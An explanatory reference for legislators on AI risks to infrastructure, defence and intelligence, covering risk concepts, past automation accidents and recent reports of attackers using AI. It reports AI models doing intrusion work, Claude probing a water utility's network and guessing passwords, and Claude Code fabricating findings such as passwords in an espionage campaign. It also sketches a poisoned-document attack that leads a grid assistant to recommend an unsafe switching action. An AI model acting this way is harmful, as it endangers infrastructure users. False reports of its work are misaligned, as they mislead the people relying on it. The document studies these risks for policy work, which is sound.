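# AI risks to critical infrastructure, defence and intelligence: what is known, what is uncertain, and how legislators can assess them

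## What is at risk and what counts as a known risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage the systems that supply a country with power, water, money and defence. Attackers can use AI to break into those systems, or tamper with AI that an operator already runs. AI can also fail without an attack, and if many operators depend on one company's product, a single fault can reach all of them. Some of these dangers are documented in accident investigations and incident reports. The evidence for others comes from laboratory tests, war games or computer models, and a few are supported only by arguments and expert guesses. To choose which of these dangers to address, legislators first need to know what the words "infrastructure", "risk" and "uncertainty" mean, and then what kind of evidence supports each claim.

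### Critical infrastructure and strategic systems

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, the term covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the definition is still law and depends on the consequences of losing a system or asset. A dam can therefore be critical even if it is unlikely to fail.

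The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the federal effort to protect infrastructure, works with 16 sectors. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists them: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

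Deciding what to list within each sector has proved harder than writing the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. A later, stricter list, which ranks assets by deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effect on national security, held 1,404 in May 2021. CISA has meanwhile tried starting from functions instead of assets, and has named 55. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, CISA breaks a function such as "supply water" down into public water systems and then into treatment plants. The choice between assets and functions matters for AI because a software company that serves a thousand small utilities may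 own nothing that belongs on a list of dams and power stations, yet the water supply may depend on it.

Strategic systems are those that national defence depends on, including weapons, command and control (the people and communications through which commanders give orders), early warning and intelligence analysis. They overlap with critical infrastructure. The defence industrial base is one of the 16 sectors, and military bases commonly buy power and water from civilian utilities. Governments keep much of the record on strategic systems secret, so outsiders can learn less about them than about critical infrastructure. US officials also use a narrower term, national security systems, for the sensitive computer systems that military, intelligence and some civilian agencies run. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* describes a presidential memorandum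 that revives a committee to set baseline security requirements for these systems. A week earlier, the president had ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of AI in warfighting and intelligence.

### A water plant and the AI inside it

A town's water treatment plant uses two kinds of computers. In the office, staff use ordinary information technology (IT) to send email, bill customers and order chemicals. On the plant floor, operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the pumps that lift water from a river, the filters, and the device that adds chlorine. Much of this work is done by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves, motors or switches. Many times a minute, a PLC on the chlorine line reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target set by an operator, and speeds up or slows down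 the dosing pump. The operator watches the readings on a screen in the control room, changes the targets, and takes over by hand if something looks wrong.

If the office computers stop, bills go out late, but if the controllers stop or follow a wrong target, the town may get water with too little or too much disinfectant, or lose pressure in its fire hydrants. Repairs are also harder on the plant floor. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, lists continuous operation, old equipment and short windows for testing among the conditions that academic security research tends to ignore. The two kinds of computer are also less separate than they once were. Network connections let operators watch and run equipment remotely, but a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a security and technology research centre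 at Georgetown University, noted that they also gave attackers new ways in.

AI can be used on either side. CSET found that infrastructure companies have for many years bought security software that uses AI to spot malicious activity, and have used similar tools for prediction. The newer uses are customer chatbots, summaries of threat reports, faster production of computer code and, most recently, AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. On the plant floor, a model might forecast tomorrow's demand for water or flag a pump that vibrates oddly. Where the output goes matters a great deal, because a forecast on the operator's screen is advice that a person can ignore, whereas a forecast that sets a PLC's target directly is a control action. Managers may not have a full list of the AI tools their staff use. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow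 AI" for tools that employees adopt without approval or any record, such as a public chatbot that a technician consults to diagnose a fault.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for similar tasks and for some that have no civilian counterpart. They use it to sort satellite and drone imagery, translate and search intercepted messages, predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and suggest targets. The distinction between advice and control matters there too, but the person who accepts or rejects the advice may have only minutes to decide and may face an adversary who wants to deceive them.

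### How AI can do harm

CISA guidance from December 2023, summarised in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts the dangers into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. In an attack using AI, a criminal might use a language model to write a convincing message in the name of the water plant's chemical supplier, leading an employee to give away a password. In an attack on an AI system, an intruder might manipulate the model that monitors the plant for abnormal flows so that it fails to raise an alarm. A failure of design and implementation can happen without an attacker. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly with agencies in six other countries, gives the example of model drift, in which a model of a physical process gradually stops matching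 the process. If the plant begins to draw on a new well, a dosing model that engineers fitted to river water may keep recommending doses for river water.

A single incident can fall into more than one category. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to help with faults and maintenance. An attacker corrupts a document source the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine, and a tired operator accepts it. The case begins as an attack on an AI system, but it succeeds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should cast doubt on it. A better design might have guarded against that. The categories are still useful because each calls for a different remedy and often a different regulator, but counts of incidents by category will depend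 on who classifies them.

This reference adds a fourth category to CISA's three, which is dependence on shared suppliers. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything an AI system needs to run, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise there can expose organisations that are otherwise independent. When several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If forty towns buy the same dosing model and the vendor sends out a faulty update, all forty have the same problem on the same morning, which is far more likely than forty unrelated breakdowns at once.

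CISA's list covers part of the risk of depending on a supplier, because it includes attacks and mistakes. But a supplier can also go bankrupt, raise its prices beyond what a small utility can pay, or withdraw a product. Treating dependence as a separate risk also has a practical benefit, because a town can assess its own plant carefully and find the risk tolerable without taking into account that the other thirty-nine towns made the same purchase.

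### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Auditors and engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything that might go wrong. GAO requires both before it accepts that an agency has evaluated a level of risk. Only one of 17 federal assessments of AI in infrastructure gave any likelihood, and none measured the level of risk by that standard.

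The simplest way to combine the probability of an event with its cost is to multiply them. To use invented figures, a mishap with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and a cost of $10 million has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and so does a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of $10 billion. The estimate for the disaster is less trustworthy because it is harder to check. A utility that has kept records for a century has probably seen the mishap and can check that estimate, but it has almost certainly not seen the disaster. A hundred years without the disaster have a probability of about 99.9% if its true yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and about 99% if the true chance is ten times higher. The utility therefore cannot determine from its records which chance is correct, though the higher one would make the expected cost $1 million a year.

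In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word risk for uncertainty that people can measure, and held that the unmeasurable kind is a different thing. Andy Stirling, who has studied and served on scientific advisory bodies, built on Knight in *Keep it complex* (2010), a commentary in *Nature*. He asks how well people know what might happen and how well they know the chances of each outcome. When they know both, they face risk in the strict sense, and Stirling accepts that probabilities work well there, as with airline safety statistics or familiar diseases. When they know the possible outcomes but not the chances, they face uncertainty. Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about how to frame the options or the harms. Two honest experts can reach opposite verdicts on an AI dosing system, for instance, if one asks whether it is safe and the other asks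 whether it is worse than the night-shift operator it would replace.

Ignorance means that nobody has identified the outcome as a possibility. Stirling's example is the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Official assessors had not formally considered this harm as a possible risk, so they had not judged how likely it was. The early warnings came from dissenters.

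Stirling also has evidence that experts understate what they do not know. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, a field with long experience of such calculations. Many of the studies gave a tiny margin of error or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not have seen this disagreement. Stirling recommends that advisers present several interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. British civil servants told him that such advice on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed it when she finally saw it.

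Decision theorists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage do not accept Knight's distinction. They hold that a person can always attach a probability to an event, if only by asking what bet they would take on it. That is a fair point about how individuals decide, but such a probability measures one person's confidence, and equally competent people may give very different ones. A committee that hears "one in a thousand" should therefore ask whether the figure comes from counted events or from the witness's judgement.

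### Three questions for every failure mode

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can stop doing its job or do harm. For each one, the distinctions above come down to three questions: has anyone observed the mechanism, can anyone estimate its frequency, and can anyone put bounds on its consequences?

A risk is known if people have observed its mechanism and can estimate its frequency and consequences from evidence. It is uncertain if the mechanism has been observed or is plausible, but nobody can yet estimate the frequency or the consequences with confidence. It is speculative if it rests on argument and nobody has observed the full chain from cause to harm. Because people may disagree about what is plausible, a reasonable rule is to count a mechanism as plausible if there has been a laboratory demonstration or a near miss, and to treat the risk as speculative if there is only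 an argument.

The three questions can have different answers for the same hazard, as they do for model drift. There is little doubt about the mechanism. Engineers have long known that a model loses accuracy when conditions change from those it was trained on, and CISA warns infrastructure operators about drift by name. The frequency is uncertain. Estimating it would require knowing how many plants run such models and how often the models go wrong, but CSET found in 2024 that the infrastructure sectors had no established channel for sharing information about AI failures and no clear idea of what counts as an AI incident. How well the consequences are known depends on the installation. An engineer can set quite a tight upper limit on the harm at one plant if the dosing pump physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose and an independent sensor stops the flow of water to the town when chlorine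 runs too low. Without those safeguards the limit is much looser, and if many plants share the model, a limit for one plant is little help in estimating the total harm.

The full chain of events in the grid assistant example from Thapa and colleagues is speculative. Its separate links are credible, and some have evidence behind them, but the paper presents the whole sequence as an illustration, not a real case. A speculative risk is not necessarily improbable, and Stirling reminds experts that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. One well-documented accident would move the chain out of the speculative class, and some years of compulsory reporting might make drift a known risk. CISA's strategy for 2030 includes helping the White House with a National Risk Register, which will identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy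 Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. At present, an accurate entry for drift would have to give a wide range for frequency or leave it blank.

Legislators can sometimes decide on a protective measure without an estimate of how likely the harm is. They can calculate the break-even probability, which is the probability of harm above which the measure is worth its cost. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would entirely prevent a loss of $500 million, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of that loss exceeds 2/500, or 1 in 250. If it would only halve the chance, the threshold rises to 1 in 125. Legislators then have to judge only whether the true probability is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it. But the calculation does need a value for the loss, so it cannot be done for a hazard whose consequences nobody can bound.

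## What accident investigations show about automated systems

Accident investigations give the most detailed evidence of how automated systems cause harm. Investigators can read computer logs, examine wreckage, question the operators and simulate the event. The four events below predate today's AI, but in each, people relied on software to classify a signal, raise an alarm or act faster than they could, as operators of AI do now.

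### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide and broke no rules, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

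The RAF board found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not check a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace. The crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft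 as its flight path changed.

US Central Command gave a narrower account. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (Defense.gov, 2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF transponder. A better transponder might well have saved this aircraft, but it would not have corrected the criteria, the training or the missing radio equipment.

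In April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If all three teams relied on the same kind of radar track, their errors were not independent.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot's design was a poor match for the war. Its operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that much friendly traffic, even a tiny error rate matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, to use an invented figure, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would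 be false. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also acknowledged that some of the crews' skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

The problem has persisted beyond the equipment used in 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that on 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

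### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The record of the Soviet false alarm is much thinner because the Soviet government never published an investigation. Most of what outsiders know comes from later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, and from the memoirs of a retired general, Yuri Votintsev.

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. He later said that he had been far from certain, but that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and knew that ground radar showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors detected sunlight reflected from high clouds and the software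 misidentified it as the flare of rocket engines.

Nobody was harmed. No one can know whether a different report from Petrov would have led to war, since senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide. As in the Tornado case, software misclassified something in conditions its designers had not properly allowed for, and the people operating it had very little time to question the result. Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy and with a second type of sensor, whereas the Patriot crew's only cross-check was an IFF challenge, and they took the lack of a reply as confirmation.

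### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure hit an area of the United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived, and some of them waited four days for power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

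FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that sounded an alarm when a line or other important equipment changed state. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled. The main computer running it failed at 14:41 and passed its work to a backup, which took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who had restarted the main machine by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check with the control room. FirstEnergy's system had nothing to warn operators that the alarms had failed, so they assumed from the lack of alarms that there were no problems.

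Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more power than its emergency rating allowed. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, had warned FirstEnergy by telephone at 14:32 about a brief interruption on a line the two companies shared, and it rang again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A technician had confirmed the interruption at American Electric Power's end of the line, but the company then dismissed its own equipment's evidence as a "fluke". The regional coordinator might have caught the mistake, but its monitoring tools were also faulty. It was 15:42 before a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating.

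By then 88 minutes had passed since the last valid alarm. The operators had far more time than the Patriot crew, but during that time they misunderstood the state of the grid. They had about 23 minutes left before a fourth line shut down at 16:05:57 and the failure began to spread beyond Ohio. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

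Nobody could have stopped the cascade once it had started. Protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit, reacted to overloads as if they were short circuits. Each disconnection shifted more power onto the remaining lines, which overloaded in turn. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

The task force identified four groups of causes. FirstEnergy had failed to understand the weaknesses of its own network, its control room operators did not know what was happening, it had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the regional bodies had given it too little support. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry body that set reliability standards, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. FirstEnergy's staff had seen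 the alarms fail before. NERC's view makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it can draw attention away from a cheap technical remedy, an independent check that warns operators when the alarms stop. The task force's first priority was to make compliance with NERC's voluntary standards mandatory, with substantial penalties, which Congress made possible in 2005.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already falling on bad economic news from Europe, plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. They traced the crash to a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index.

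An investor used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A sale of that size, about $4.1 billion, would usually take five hours, but the program did it in 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a lawyer's note that draws on The New York Times.

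The rule wrongly assumed that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales. Pete Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, passed contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. In an invented example, if 1,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 90 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 10,000, the program sells 900, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. Each program followed its own rule, but together they pushed the price down faster than any of their owners intended.

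At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was nearly 990 points, or 9.1%, below its opening level. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that traders who exploit price differences between markets had carried the disruption from one market to another. The harm was financial and fell on those who sold near the bottom. The investor's staff could have chosen a slower method beforehand, but they could hardly have kept up with the fall once it was under way. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, recorded a 12.75-point drop in the futures price in about half a second. This triggered an automatic five-second pause, after which the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

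The causes of the crash are still disputed. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash, but accepts that their selling made the fall worse. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the same market that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to charges that included such trading, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed. Regulators with access to trading records had published an explanation less than five months after the crash without identifying him.

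### How far the lessons apply to modern AI

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists both Patriot shootings as AI incidents and files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under them. But Patriot classified targets using rules that a programmer could write down, and the RAF board could judge those rules too broad. A modern neural network learns its behaviour from data and usually has no comparable list of rules for an investigator to read or an engineer to correct. They would have to test it on many examples to find out where it goes wrong, and might still miss an important failure.

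An AI model may also fail in ways that are harder to notice. An independent check could quite easily have detected that FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped producing output. A model whose accuracy has drifted may go on producing plausible forecasts, so a check that it is still running would find nothing wrong. But a modern system that combined radar with flight plans and the position of every friendly aircraft might have recognised the Tornado. A committee cannot judge from these events whether AI would make such mistakes more or less often than the older software did.

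Findings about human and organisational weaknesses apply to AI much more readily, because these weaknesses do not depend on how the software reaches its output. An operator with one minute and no second source of information is in much the same position whether a written rule or a neural network classified the target. A water company whose IT staff repair an AI monitor without telling the control room would be repeating FirstEnergy's mistake. Feedback can also arise between any programs that respond to one another's actions, including AI agents, although newer evidence is needed to establish how often it does. Experiments on automation bias directly test how readily people defer to a machine, and recent incidents with AI agents involve the technology itself.

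In automated systems, people have observed misclassification in unfamiliar conditions, silent failure of monitoring, decisions made with too little time, and feedback between programs. These mechanisms therefore pass the first of the three questions that separate known from uncertain risks, but only for automation in general. None of the investigations reports how often they occur in AI systems, so for AI they are uncertain risks.

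### The accidents that automation prevented

A serious objection to learning from accidents is that investigators study the disasters that happen, not those that automation prevents. A collection of accident reports will therefore make automation look more dangerous than it is, even if every report is accurate.

The Patriot record is unusual because the Defense Science Board counted successes as well. Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or loss of life. How rare the system's errors look depends on what they are divided by. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but if the two aircraft are counted with the nine missiles, two of eleven targets were friendly, or nearly one in five. The second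 figure matters more to a crew deciding whether to trust an alarm, and the first to a pilot planning a flight, though many sorties may never have come near a battery. Neither figure shows how many people would have died if the crews had faced the same missiles with less automation.

The other accidents also provide evidence for automation. In 2010, the exchange's automatic pause halted the fall in E-mini prices. Automatically disconnecting customers might have confined the 2003 blackout to part of Ohio, and the investigators of that blackout criticised a lack of automation as well as a failure of it.

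Accident records can also understate risk, because near misses seldom become public. The 1983 alarm became public only after the Cold War. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises before it failed in combat, and was puzzled that these warnings, which involved no deaths, had never led to a robust repair. To compare automated and manual operation fairly, a committee would need counts of use, successes, failures and near misses for both under similar conditions, but accident reports supply mainly the failures.

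## Reports of attackers using AI against infrastructure

Since late 2025, security companies, an AI developer and US government agencies have described attackers using AI against infrastructure or the organisations that run it. Unlike the accident investigations, these reports concern AI itself, but they rest on less evidence because security analysts often have to work from files that an intruder left behind.

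### An intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026 someone broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The same intruder attacked several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered some of the intruder's material in late February and asked Dragos, an OT security company, for help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items of this material, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

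The intruder used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude helped to plan the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while the GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The intruder asked Claude to survey the office network but did not tell it to look for industrial equipment. Claude found a server that passes data between OT and the office, and identified it as a valuable target because it probably led towards the plant's controls. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder breached the OT by any other route.

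Dragos concluded that AI had reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed but had supplied no new way to attack industrial equipment. Claude's main tool had 17,000 lines of code, all based on publicly known techniques. A second tool, for controlling computers the intruder had already taken over, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos judged that AI had compressed days or weeks of such work into hours. The intruder showed no real knowledge of OT but identified an industrial target within hours of entering the network. Dragos also wrote that it had not seen any attacker use AI that could compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype about such attacks.

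The files are good evidence of what Claude did. The time it saved is harder to establish because nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI, and Dragos was comparing it with how long analysts generally expect manual work to take. WaterISAC, which shares threat information among US water utilities, went further than Dragos and told its members in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI was expanding the pool of attackers able to target OT. That is a reasonable inference, given that this attacker had no background in the field, but a single case cannot show how many other such attackers there are.

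### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for a widely used family of Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026, CISA advisory AA26-231A) told operators that the threat was active and "not a theoretical risk". It was mostly a threat to manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

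The agencies described attackers who searched the internet for poorly protected controllers and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers also read data from controllers and wrote data to them. Writing data is more serious than searching, because a controller acts on what is in its memory. The agencies thought the activity might be reconnaissance, a test or preparation for a later attack, and judged that the attackers probably meant to develop their capabilities and prepare to disrupt infrastructure.

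The agencies did not report any plant stoppages, broken equipment or harm to people. They list safety incidents and equipment damage as consequences that unauthorised access could have. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* also notes that the agencies mention no high-impact attacks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing.

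The five agencies did not say how many controllers the attackers had reached, who the attackers were, or how they could tell that AI had written the scripts. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such work requires, but gave no measurement. They also warned of a "high-probability attack scenario" without giving a probability. They may well have good evidence, since intelligence agencies see a great deal that outsiders do not, and publishing it could help the attackers. Without that evidence, however, readers cannot check the claim about AI.

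### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

Three weeks before the Siemens advisory, attackers interfered with water systems in several states. Minnesota was the first to report a wave of incidents, at least 30 of them on 26 and 27 July, according to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) states that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by 30 July. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later gave a figure of at least a dozen states, citing unnamed sources.

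CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, according to a statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The number of utilities targeted may be lower, because one utility may have exposed equipment at several sites, and some of the targeted systems may not have been disrupted. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number of US public water systems at 152,000. Even if 100 exposed systems each belonged to a different public water system, about one in 1,500 would have been targeted. To estimate the danger to a utility that has left a controller open to the internet, a committee would also need to know how many utilities have done so.

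The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of PLCs, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA reported flooding and loss of pressure, which they warned can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Utilities may then tell customers to boil their water. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026). The victims were of all sizes and included organisations with mature security programmes. SecurityWeek, however, found no confirmed disruption of water supply. The accounts are compatible if "disruption" means that the taps ran dry, but the reported flooding and loss of pressure are still physical effects.

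The harm to each utility depended partly on what its controllers did and whether its staff could run the equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside companies, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack on one customer after another. If so, dependence on shared suppliers made the July attacks worse, which could have happened without any AI product.

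Many people blame Iran, which has been in conflict with the United States since February 2026, but Reuters reported on 19 August that federal officials had not formally linked Iran to the water attacks. US agencies had warned in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting PLCs in US infrastructure, and they updated the warning on 22 July, four days before the wave in Minnesota, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. On 31 July President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible, and blamed Minnesota instead. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for a Washington think tank, treats the attacks as Iranian.

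By November the attribution was firmer but still informal. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reports that US officials and outside experts believe Iranian hackers carried out a series of attacks on water systems, which NPR dates to August. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that Iranian state groups and their sympathisers had targeted water and other sectors since the conflict began, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. His statement describes hostile activity since February in general terms and does not establish who locked operators out of their controllers in July.

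### Whether AI caused any of the disruption

Neither of the two main official documents links AI to the July disruptions. The FBI and EPA did not mention AI, and at that point the FBI had seen the attacks only on Rockwell Automation PLCs. The Siemens advisory refers to AI many times but never to the July attacks. Some journalists nevertheless conflated the two campaigns. Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the attacks on water systems. Tom's Hardware reported in *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* that the agencies had accused Iranian hackers, although the agencies named nobody.

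The same people may be behind both campaigns, and they may have used AI in July without leaving signs of it, but they would hardly have needed it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) calls the pattern behind the attacks "surprisingly simple": most of the affected systems were PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet. Taking those controllers off the public internet would protect them whether or not the next attacker uses AI.

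The Israeli news site ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* ("Not only missiles and drones") describes an October attack on more than 700 businesses in France that disabled refrigeration, spoiled food and started fires. Investigators attributed it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found signs that CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group associated with the Guards, had built access to several AI models into the infrastructure it uses for attacks. Other evidence suggested links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude. But nobody had proved that the models were used in the attacks themselves.

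Attackers can also get from office computers to industrial ones without any reported help from AI. A US official told NPR that hackers had broken into commercial ships through known flaws in their network equipment and had then moved from the ships' IT to their OT. The Monterrey intruder had failed to make that move. The government believed the hackers had compromised up to 50 vessels. The official said they could have affected propulsion and steering, but gave no example of them doing so.

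Physical harm from an AI-assisted attack therefore counts as an uncertain risk. It is more than speculative because Monterrey was a near miss, and the July attacks showed what can happen once an intruder controls the equipment. However, there is no well-documented public case in which AI helped an attacker take control of the equipment and physical harm followed.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

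The best-known report of hacking by AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of these belong to critical infrastructure sectors, but the group was after information and Anthropic reported no physical disruption.

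Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The company reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

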